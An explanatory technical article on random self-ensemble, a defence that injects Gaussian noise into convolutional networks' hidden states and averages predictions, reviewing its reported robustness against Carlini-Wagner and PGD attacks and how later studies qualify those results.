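# Random self-ensemble: Gaussian noise on hidden states at test time as a defence against adversarial examples

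## What are adversarial examples, and how can noise be used against them?

Random self-ensemble (RSE) is a defence for neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method. The network adds fresh random noise to its intermediate results every time it runs, and the final prediction is an average over several runs.

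### From image to label

In the usual 8-bit format, each pixel of a colour image has three whole-number values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers normally divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in this field, is a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers.

A neural network passes that vector through a chain of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the chain as

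F(x) = softmax(Fₙ(… F₂(F₁(x)) …))

Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned in training, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolution layer, the kind that matters for RSE, the same small grid of weights slides across the whole image. The vector that one layer passes to the next is a hidden state (also "features" or "activations"). The last layer produces one number per class, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the prediction. Most people call the softmax outputs probabilities, but Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, points out that they are uncalibrated confidence scores, and a wrong answer can get a very high score.

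### Small changes that flip the label

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, on every network they studied. In their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of typically about 0.06 per pixel (on a 0-to-1 scale) reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise, meaning independent random numbers from a bell curve, left accuracy at 51% even with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

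A tiny deliberate change to an input can do much more harm than a huge random one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a single weighted sum, w·x, over n inputs. Adding a perturbation η to the input shifts the sum by w·η. If an attacker can move each input by at most ε, and moves each one in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the contributions add up and the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m, random signs typically shift the sum by only about εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so √n is about 55, and the deliberate change shifts the sum about 55 times as far. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the effect carries over because designers make modern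 networks behave nearly linearly so that they are easier to train.

The size of the perturbation δ, the altered image minus the original, can be measured by its L2 or L∞ ("L-infinity") norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation budget is a cap on one of these norms. For CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard RobustBench, surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), uses caps of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. The L∞ cap lets each colour value go up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change every value of every pixel this way at once. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, well over the L2 cap, so results under the two norms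 are not interchangeable.

All the experiments measure a model's clean accuracy, the percentage of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the percentage it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

### How attackers find them

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. An attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss, with the weights fixed. Both use the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases. Backpropagation computes the gradient in one sweep back through the layers.

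The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The method is crude but often works. On MNIST, with a large ε of 0.25, it raised one undefended network's error rate to 89.4%.

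Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. For an L∞ budget, Proj simply clips each value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses bunched closely together. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments were on ordinary networks, where the gradient at a given image is the same every time one computes it. Noise at prediction time takes that away.

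The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually written C&W, solves a different problem. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance, while C&W looks for the nearest image that the network gets wrong. In its L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

In the untargeted version, where any wrong label counts as success, g is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing a misclassification relative to keeping the perturbation small. In an MNIST test, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but became less effective, because its perturbations were larger than necessary. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples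 Library* (2016), which documents a software toolkit for such attacks, mentions fixing c as a way to save time.

A fixed c is easy to mistake for a budget, and Liu and colleagues tabulate their main comparison for RSE in exactly this form, as accuracy at c = 0.01, c = 0.03 and so on up to 0.2. What c actually does follows from the formula. Leaving the image alone costs c · g(x). A perturbation that just succeeds costs ‖δ‖₂². Success is therefore the cheaper outcome only if the perturbation is shorter than √(c · g(x)). At c = 0.01, a lead of 10 between the top two logits gives the attack a reach of about 0.32 in L2, and a lead of 2.5 gives it a reach of about 0.16. Halving all of a network's logits would change none of its predictions, yet the same c would then amount to a weaker attack. So two networks "at c = 0.03" may have faced perturbations of quite different lengths, and neither figure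 belongs next to an accuracy at 8/255. (Liu and colleagues also plot the average L2 distortion, which is easier to compare.)

### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either labels or scores, for images they choose. Some black-box attackers don't query the target at all. They craft adversarial examples on their own network and rely on transfer, meaning that many of these examples also fool other networks.

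Accuracy can differ widely between these settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 45.8% under 20-step white-box PGD and 86.0% when the perturbations were computed on an undefended copy of the same network.

Full knowledge of a model also helps an attacker only if the attack makes use of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, making use of how it works. Standard PGD can fail against a network with an unusual component merely because the component interferes with PGD. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although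 almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own inventors. They used existing techniques, fitted more carefully to each defence. The main reason for caution with any robustness figure in this field is that it is only an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

The defence that has held up best under such scrutiny is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisers:

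min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker picks the worst δ within the budget, and the defender trains the weights θ to do best against it. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum, and each weight update uses the resulting images. This is slow, and it lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues its 45.8% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Results have improved a good deal since, and noise-based defences have to compete with them. Among the 98 models that Bunzel counted for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifiers.

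### Where the noise goes

The simplest way to use noise is to add it to the training images and nowhere else. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST as a control for adversarial training. Against the fast gradient sign method, a network trained with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel had an error rate of 86.2%, and one trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε had 90.4%. Without any defence the figure was 89.4%, and adversarial training brought it down to 17.9%. The cancellation argument accounts for the failure: noise averages out in any weighted sum, so training almost never meets the particular direction that an attacker would choose. (The noise here was no larger than the attack. Much stronger noise could behave differently.)

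Noise can also be added inside the network during training only. A familiar example is dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step and uses all of them at prediction time. Dropout is meant to stop the network from memorising its training set, and Goodfellow and colleagues report that it gives no significant protection against adversarial examples. After training, a network with dropout is a fixed function, like one trained on noisy images, so a white-box attacker can compute its exact gradient.

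RSE adds noise during both training and prediction. It places a noise layer before every convolution layer, and each noise layer adds a freshly drawn random vector to its input. Similarly, Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout running during prediction to estimate how uncertain the network is.

A network of this kind is a stochastic classifier: its output for a fixed input varies from one run to the next. Tramèr and colleagues write it as f_r(x), where r stands for all the random numbers in one run, or noisy pass. The averaged prediction is the expected output over r, and in practice one estimates it from n passes:

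E_r[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · (f_r₁(x) + … + f_rₙ(x))

The label is the class with the largest average over the noisy passes. If the network labels an image of a ship correctly in 70 of 100 noisy passes, a single pass will be wrong about 30% of the time, but the average of many passes will usually be right. A robust accuracy for a stochastic classifier is therefore incomplete without the number of passes used for each prediction. As that number grows, the averaged prediction approaches a fixed function of the image, which has its own adversarial examples at some distance from the original image.

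Noise might increase that distance, so that an attacker has to change the image more. Or it might leave the distance about the same but randomise the gradient in each pass, so that PGD and C&W step in the wrong directions. Measured robust accuracy would rise in both cases, but in the second the gain would last only until an attacker averaged the gradient over many noise draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Liu and colleagues hope for both effects. They argue that training with noise makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the input, and they also say that one role of the noise at test time is "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks".

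## How does random self-ensemble work, and what did its authors report?

Liu and colleagues start from an ordinary image classifier and put a noise layer before every convolution layer, so each block of the network computes

hₖ₊₁ = Fₖ(hₖ + εₖ), with εₖ ~ N(0, σₖ²)

Here hₖ is the vector that enters block k (h₀ is the image itself), Fₖ is the convolution and the simpler steps that follow it, and N(0, σₖ²) is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σₖ. Most of the published results are for VGG16, which has 13 convolution layers and therefore 13 noise layers. For a CIFAR-10 image, the first noise layer draws 3,072 random numbers. The second draws 65,536, because VGG16's first convolution turns the image into 64 grids of 32 by 32 values.

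Noise layers have no weights to learn. Backpropagation passes gradients through them unchanged, because the derivative of h + ε with respect to h is 1. The noise affects the gradient only by changing the inputs to later layers. An attacker with the weights can therefore differentiate the network as easily as the defender can, but gets a slightly different gradient with each noise draw.

### Training and prediction, step by step

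Training is ordinary gradient descent with the noise switched on. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a training image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ.
2. Draw fresh noise ε for every noise layer.
3. Run the noisy network f_ε and compute the gradient of the loss ℓ(f_ε(w, xᵢ), yᵢ) with respect to the weights w.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient.

The network meets the same photograph many times in the course of training, and practically never with the same noise. To classify a new image, the procedure is:

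1. Start every class with a score of 0.
2. Draw fresh noise for every noise layer, run the network once, and add its softmax outputs to the scores.
3. Repeat the previous step until there have been n noisy passes.
4. Predict the class with the highest score.

Dividing the scores by n would give the average probabilities, and the same class would win. Adding probabilities can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose three noisy passes give "ship" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and give "truck" the rest. Ship wins two of the three passes, but RSE predicts truck because the third pass favours it strongly enough to make its total higher, 1.80 against 1.20.

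The name comes from ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. Ensembles were already known to improve robustness somewhat, but they take up a lot of storage. Liu and colleagues point out that AlexNet, an older image classifier, needs 240 MB, so 100 copies would need 24 GB. RSE stores one set of weights and gets a different model from each draw of the noise, so they describe it as an ensemble of infinitely many models that needs no extra memory. It does save memory, but its models all have the same weights, so they also make many of the same errors, and averaging removes only the errors that vary with the noise.

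### Settings and running cost

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the inner noise has 0.1, and each prediction averages 50 noisy passes. The network for STL-10, another image dataset, uses the same settings. ResNeXt, a network whose layers contain parallel branches, uses a standard deviation of 0.1 for both kinds of noise.

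Input noise of 0.2 is heavy. It typically changes each colour value by about 50 on a 255-step scale, and the noise vector for a whole CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 11. In the same experiments, deliberate perturbations with an average length of 0.21 fooled the undefended network almost every time. The network can learn to classify images despite random noise fifty times as long because random changes mostly cancel.

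Liu and colleagues gave the input noise for VGG16 as 0.4 in an earlier preprint. They changed this value in the final version without explaining why, although the accuracies in the main table stayed the same. Later work uses the published values. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), a study of defences against black-box attacks, describes RSE with noise values of 0.2 and 0.1.

Training takes about as much computation as usual, because each step still needs only one forward and one backward pass. Prediction with n passes takes n times the computation of a single pass. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images levels off at about 10 passes, and earlier if the noise is weaker, so they regard 10 as enough in practice. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same first and last authors, puts the noise on the weights and similarly reports that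 10 to 20 passes are enough.

The gain runs out so soon because a few passes already average away most of the noise. If the probability of a class varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 10 passes has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the average of 50 passes about 0.03. Going from 10 to 50 passes will mostly change the labels of images on which two classes are almost tied, which is rare for clean photographs.

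The effect of averaging under attack depends on the attack's strength. When the C&W attack's constant c was below 0.4, averaging 50 passes gave an accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than a single pass. When c was above 1, where the average perturbation was longer than 0.93, a single pass was more accurate. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a strong attack fools most of the noisy passes, so the average is wrong while an individual pass may still be right by chance. For example, if an altered photograph fools 80 passes out of 100, the average will almost always be wrong, but a single pass will be right 20% of the time. This is still a weak defence, because an attacker who can submit the image again will soon succeed.

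### Why noisy training suits an averaged prediction

When Liu and colleagues added noise at prediction time to a network trained without it, the network's accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%, even with averaging. Training with noise prevents this drop, and they give a short mathematical argument for why it should.

The usual training loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Noise in the network makes p vary from pass to pass, so p_ε denotes its value for a noise draw ε. Training then minimises the mean loss over noise draws, E[−log p_ε], averaged over the training images. Each step estimates the gradient from a single draw. This estimate is rough but right on average, and the errors tend to cancel over many thousands of steps.

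Prediction works in the other order. RSE averages the probabilities first, so the loss of its final answer is −log E[p_ε], and no step of the training algorithm minimises that directly. The two quantities are related by Jensen's inequality, which applies because −log is a convex function (its graph curves upwards):

E[−log p_ε] ≥ −log E[p_ε]

If three noisy passes give the correct class a probability of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.70, their losses are 0.598, 0.916 and 0.357, with a mean of 0.624. The mean probability is 0.55, which has a loss of only 0.598. For any set of probabilities, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean loss of the passes. Reducing the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction.

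The gap between the two sides depends on how much the passes disagree. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 also average to 0.55, so the loss of the averaged prediction is again 0.598, but the mean loss is now 0.955. A network can thus reduce its training loss by making its noisy passes agree, even if their average does not change. This agreement is useful because the defence will run on only 10 passes.

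The inequality also implies that the averaged prediction gives the correct label for any image with a mean noisy loss below 0.693. This is −log 0.5, so below it the correct class has more than half of the average probability, and no other class can have more. The first example, at 0.624, meets this condition. The second doesn't, although its averaged prediction is just as good.

Liu and colleagues then replace the correct class in the last expression with the predicted class, which weakens the conclusion. The inequality still holds, because the predicted class has the highest average probability and its −log is therefore smaller or equal. But the expression no longer measures error. Suppose the averaged network gives a photograph of a ship 0.90 for truck and 0.05 for ship. The loss for the correct class is 3.00, which is very bad, but the same formula gives only 0.105 for the predicted class.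 A low value in the final expression shows that the network is confident, but its prediction may be wrong. Liu and colleagues called this quantity the "inference loss" in the preprint and "inference confidence" in the published version, which is the better name. The case for RSE's training procedure depends on the previous line, which still uses the correct class.

Noise in hidden units has also been used outside RSE and security. The RSE authors credit the idea to *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (2017), which treats a network with noisy hidden units as a probability model and shows that training it means optimising the likelihood averaged over the noise. *Noisin* (2018) applies the same bound to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, and adds noise to improve language modelling.

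The inequality still holds for an adversarial image, but it may not be useful. Training lowers the mean loss on images like those in the training set. If an attacker finds a perturbation that makes the mean loss high, the upper bound is high too, and the averaged prediction can be wrong. To support robustness, the authors rely on their experiments and on a separate argument that training with noise limits how fast the loss can change with the input.

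### Results against the Carlini and Wagner attack

Liu and colleagues presented the final version at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2018, when C&W was among the strongest known attacks and AutoAttack, now a standard test, did not yet exist.

The authors ran three main comparisons, using VGG16 and ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels. They left out MNIST because existing defences already worked fairly well on it. They used a white-box, untargeted C&W attack, which is harder to defend against than the targeted form, and they state that the attacker knew about the randomness. An image counted as correctly classified if the network got the original right and the attack then failed to find an adversarial example.

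For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were as follows, with the value of c at the head of each column:

| Defence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |
| Bounded activations and training noise | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
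| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |

The abstract's main claim comes from the column for c = 0.03, where RSE's accuracy is 86%, the best rival's is 48% and the undefended network's is less than 10%. The first column also gives an idea of how much the noise reduces accuracy on clean images. Every image that RSE classifies correctly under attack must have been classified correctly beforehand, so its clean accuracy can hardly be below 90%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

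The same c can amount to a weaker attack on one network than on another, so the perturbation sizes that Liu and colleagues report are better evidence. At an average L2 distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the undefended VGG16 and about 20% of the time against RSE. That difference is large, but the distortion is small compared with RobustBench's L2 cap of 0.5 for the same dataset. When c was large enough to defeat every defence in the comparison, including RSE, the attack needed the largest perturbations against RSE. So the noise did force the attack to make larger perturbations, at least with the optimiser that the authors used.

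They plot the results for ResNeXt and STL-10 as curves, and RSE again performs best under strong attacks. The other defences are less consistent. Combining bounded activations with training noise helps ResNeXt, but on STL-10 it does worse than no defence.

The authors also ran a small targeted test, in which the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label. They attacked a single CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship nine times, once for each other class. RSE required the largest distortion for six of the nine targets. Getting the ship classified as a dog took a distortion of 31.90 with RSE and 7.99 without any defence, but for a horse the figures were almost the same, 9.45 and 9.22. A test on one photograph is too small to support any general conclusion.

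### How strong were the rivals?

The margins in the table look less impressive given that RSE was compared with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Carlini and Wagner had designed their C&W attack partly to break defensive distillation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that distillation does not work properly against it.

The adversarial training in the table is a weak version of the method. It uses the single-step fast gradient sign method, with perturbation sizes drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. That is about 26 to 77 of the 255 steps, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. The network is therefore trained on perturbations that are much larger and less precise than those C&W produces. Under C&W at c = 0.01, the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the undefended one.

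The strongest rival in the table combines BReLU, an activation function that confines each hidden value to the range from 0 to 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on the training images. Carlini and Wagner had already broken this combination in November 2017, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They rebuilt the defence from its published description and ran their standard L2 attack on the first 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class, and the attack succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10 the defence raised the average distortion only from 0.56 to 0.67, and training noise without BReLU raised it to 0.66.

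The same defence has 48% accuracy in one paper and none in the other mainly because the two papers set c differently. Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable c for each image, so their attack could go as far as it needed to, and the result that matters is the distance. Liu and colleagues held c at 0.03, which stops the attack early on many images. Their 86% for RSE comes from the same kind of test, so it doesn't mean that 86% of the images have no adversarial example nearby.

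The most important comparison is with PGD adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues. Liu and colleagues added this comparison for the published version, training with an L∞ budget of 8/256 and plotting accuracy for distortions of up to 0.05. PGD training did slightly better than RSE, but they argue for RSE on the grounds that PGD training took about ten times as long.

Once trained, RSE needs 10 to 50 passes to classify an image, while an adversarially trained network needs only one. RSE therefore takes less compute overall for someone who trains often and classifies little. A busy service that runs one network for months would soon use more compute on the extra passes than it saved in training.

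The follow-up paper allows a rough estimate of RSE's accuracy under an ordinary perturbation budget. Under PGD with an L∞ cap of 0.035, or about 9/255, a VGG network kept 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and 45.4% with Adv-BNN. Liu and colleagues, who also invented RSE, report in the abstract that Adv-BNN gained 14 percentage points over both adversarial training and RSE, so RSE must have kept roughly 31% as well. That was real progress over the undefended networks of 2018, but it is much lower than the 86% figure.

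### How did the attack handle the noise?

The C&W attack minimises a loss that depends on the network's logits. In RSE the logits change with every draw of the noise, so an attacker has to choose how to compute the gradient. The attacker can draw the noise once per step, or use expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws per step. Averaging takes longer but leads more reliably towards an image that fools the averaged prediction.

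Liu and colleagues do not specify in the main text of their 2018 paper which option they chose. They write that the attack's objective "will change accordingly" to take the randomisation into account, and leave the details to the supplement. For the method they cite Athalye and Carlini's short note *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), which has no objective for attacking an ensemble. Athalye and Carlini attacked two other defences and reduced both to 0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with perturbations of at most 4/255. One of the two, Pixel Deflection, replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The only allowance they describe for this randomness is in the scoring, where they counted a targeted attack as successful if the network gave the target label 9 times out of 10.

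The preprint's table has the same accuracies, but its description of the attack doesn't mention any adaptation to the noise. An unmodified C&W attack on a network with noise layers would still draw fresh noise at every step, because the network does so each time it runs. The attack in the table therefore most likely used one draw per step.

The appendix to Adv-BNN gives the same recipe for attacking random networks in general. Liu and colleagues argue that one draw per step is enough because the noise cancels over many steps. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, tested this on Liu and colleagues' STL-10 network at an L∞ budget of 0.035. Accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3% when the attack averaged the gradient over several draws at each step, and running the single-draw attack for longer did not lower accuracy as much. If the RSE figures also come from single-draw attacks, they are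 probably too high as well.

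## Why keep the noise on at test time instead of only in training?

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the noise on at test time: it hampers attacks that follow the gradient, and averaging several different passes can improve accuracy. The drawbacks are that each image needs 10 to 50 passes and each pass is less accurate than it would be without noise. A defender could avoid both drawbacks by training the network with noise and then switching it off.

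Training with noise also changes the network's weights, and this effect remains even if the noise is later switched off. Liu and colleagues write that noisy training helps the optimiser find "a stable convolution filter that is robust to perturbed input". If these weights account for most of RSE's robustness, the extra passes at test time add too little to justify the compute they use.

A single weighted sum w·x shows why noisy training could have this effect. Noise with standard deviation σ on every input gives the sum a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 length of the weight vector. An attacker with an L2 budget of r can shift the sum by at most r‖w‖₂. Reducing ‖w‖₂ to limit the noise therefore reduces the attacker's maximum shift by the same factor.

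Suppose a network has to detect a brightness difference of 0.1 between two regions of an image. If it compares one pixel from each region, RSE's input noise of 0.2 gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.28, which is too large for reliable detection. If it compares the averages of 25 pixels from each region, the standard deviation falls to 0.057, and an L2 attacker can shift the difference only a fifth as far for a given perturbation size. An L∞ attacker can shift the difference by 2ε in either case, because it can change every pixel by ε.

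### The four combinations

Liu and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10 against the C&W attack with noise in both training and testing, in only one of them, and in neither. They plot the results as curves, and the table combines their description of those curves with accuracies from their main experiment on the same network.

| Noise in training | Noise at prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes (RSE) | 90% at c = 0.01 |
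| Yes | No | Less accurate than RSE under weaker attacks |
| No | Yes | About 20% with no attack at all |
| No | No | 92% with no attack, 30% at c = 0.01 |

The RSE paper concludes from the second row that averaging at test time is crucial. But switching off the noise also makes the gradient exact, so the attack works better, while all passes become identical and averaging them has no effect. Either change could explain the lower accuracy. If the exact gradient explains it, a better attack on RSE would reduce its accuracy to the same level.

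The description of this row is also ambiguous. According to the text, the noise layers are absent at prediction time, but the formula beside it, f_ε(w, x), is the paper's notation for a single noisy pass. If the curve shows single noisy passes, it measures the benefit of averaging, not the effect of switching the noise off.

### Why noise at test time alone fails

The 20% accuracy in the third row already includes averaging over passes, and random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. If the noise only scattered the predictions around the right answer, averaging would have recovered most of the accuracy. The noise evidently pushes many images towards the same wrong classes on repeated passes.

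Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, attribute this kind of failure to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it meets in use. Ordinary training rewards any filter that works on clean inputs, including one that compares two individual pixels. Heavy noise makes such a filter useless, and in VGG16 the later layers add more noise.

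Their remedy is to train with the same noise used at test time, so that the training and test distributions match. This preserves most of the accuracy even when the noise is heavy. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.8% without noise and 82.4% with Gaussian noise of 0.5 added to the image in both training and testing. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so this equals 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, slightly more than RSE uses.

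Accuracy can collapse suddenly as test-only noise increases. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, added noise to a network's weights instead of its hidden states. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. At 0.02, noise at test time alone reduced the network to random guessing. Training with noise restored the accuracy and let them raise the noise to 0.07, at which point the network gained robustness but lost some accuracy on clean images. As a rough rule, they found that a network needs noisy training once the noise is about as large as the standard deviation of the values it is added to.

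Weaker noise can be added to a pretrained model, as in some defences against attackers who can only query it, but *Beyond False Stability* (2026) notes that test-time noise defences for vision-language models often lower clean accuracy too. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that perturbations not used in training gave almost no robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Does switching the noise off cause a shift too?

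A network trained with noise and then run without it also receives unfamiliar inputs, so it might lose accuracy for the same reason. Research on chips with noisy computations gives mixed evidence on how much a mismatch between training and test noise matters. In *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization* (2020), an ImageNet network trained at one noise level lost accuracy sharply when the test noise moved away from that level. In *Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018), noisy training improved accuracy even when the two levels differed, but those results include the much easier MNIST digits.

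*Neural SDE* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which shares its first and last authors with RSE, directly measured the effect of switching the noise off at test time. Its networks treat depth as continuous time and add noise throughout. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 81.63% without any noise. Additive Gaussian noise raised it to 83.65% when used only in training, and to 83.89% when used in both phases with averaged predictions. With noise modelled on dropout, the corresponding figures were 83.60% and 84.55%. Most of the gain came from noise in training, and switching it off at test time lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

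Test-time noise made a bigger difference on photographs degraded by blur, fog and similar defects. At the most severe level, accuracy was 53.02% without noise, 53.81% with dropout-style noise in training only, and 55.99% with noise in both training and testing. These networks used fairly weak noise, and the study did not compare noise on and off under attack.

On clean images, averaging mainly recovers accuracy lost to the noise, and a network with its noise switched off does not lose that accuracy in the first place. Averaging 50 noisy passes does beat a single noisy pass, but that is not a reason to have noise at test time.

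### When averaging helps and when it hurts

Averaging helps RSE under weak attacks and hurts it under strong ones, which fool most of the noisy passes. A voting calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that there are two classes, that each noisy pass is right with probability p, and that the majority of three passes decides. The passes are independent because each draws its own noise, so the majority is right with probability

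p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.7 this is 0.784, which is better than a single pass, but for p = 0.3 it is 0.216, which is worse. More passes strengthen both effects. With 51 passes, the majority is right more than 99% of the time in the first case and less than 1% in the second. RSE adds up probabilities instead of counting votes, but behaves in much the same way.

The accuracy on a whole test set depends on how many images fall on each side. Here is an invented example with 100 images:

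| | Right in 90% of passes | Right in few passes | Single pass | Average of many passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 90 images | 10 images (10% of passes) | 82% | 90% |
| Strong attack | 20 images | 80 images (20% of passes) | 34% | 20% |

Under the strong attack, 16 of the 34 correct answers from single passes are correct only because of a chance noise draw, on images that the model now usually misclassifies.

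Dziedzic and Krishnan reach the same explanation, but they go too far in concluding that averaging is an inappropriate way to increase robustness, since it magnifies errors under strong attacks and slows the network down. Averaging improves RSE wherever the defence works at all. In Liu and colleagues' test, averaging became harmful when the average perturbation was longer than 0.93 in L2, nearly twice the usual CIFAR-10 cap of 0.5. By then most noisy passes are wrong and the defence has failed anyway.

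### Switching the noise off under attack

The best evidence on sturdier weights comes from networks modelled on the brain. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first block of an image classifier with a fixed simulation of the primate visual cortex (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*). The simulation has filters that respond to stripes and edges, followed by a noise layer that imitates the variability of real neurons. They called the full network a VOneNet and trained the rest of it on ImageNet in the ordinary way, with the noise on.

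They attacked it with PGD under several small budgets, averaging ten gradient samples at every step to allow for the noise. Averaged over these attacks, the accuracies were:

- 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet50 classifier
- 51.1% for the VOneNet based on it, with noise in both phases
- about 20.5% for a VOneNet with no noise in either phase

They then switched off the noise in the noise-trained VOneNet during both the attack and the prediction. It kept more than half of its gain over ResNet50, so its accuracy must have been above roughly 34%. At least 13 of the 30.6 points that the noise added therefore came from training with it, and at most about 17 came from having it on at test time. Noise in the attacker's gradients cannot explain the gain from training, because the attacker had exact gradients once the noise was off, but it may explain some of the rest.

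Training with noise does not always produce more robust weights. Dapello and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 trained on noisy images and on photographs repainted in other styles. It resisted ordinary image defects well, but its accuracy under the same attacks was only 17.3%. Adding the cortex-like noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, in both training and testing, gave less than half of the VOneNet's improvement. The benefit evidently depends on which features receive the noise, so we can't assume that the VOneNet figures apply to RSE.

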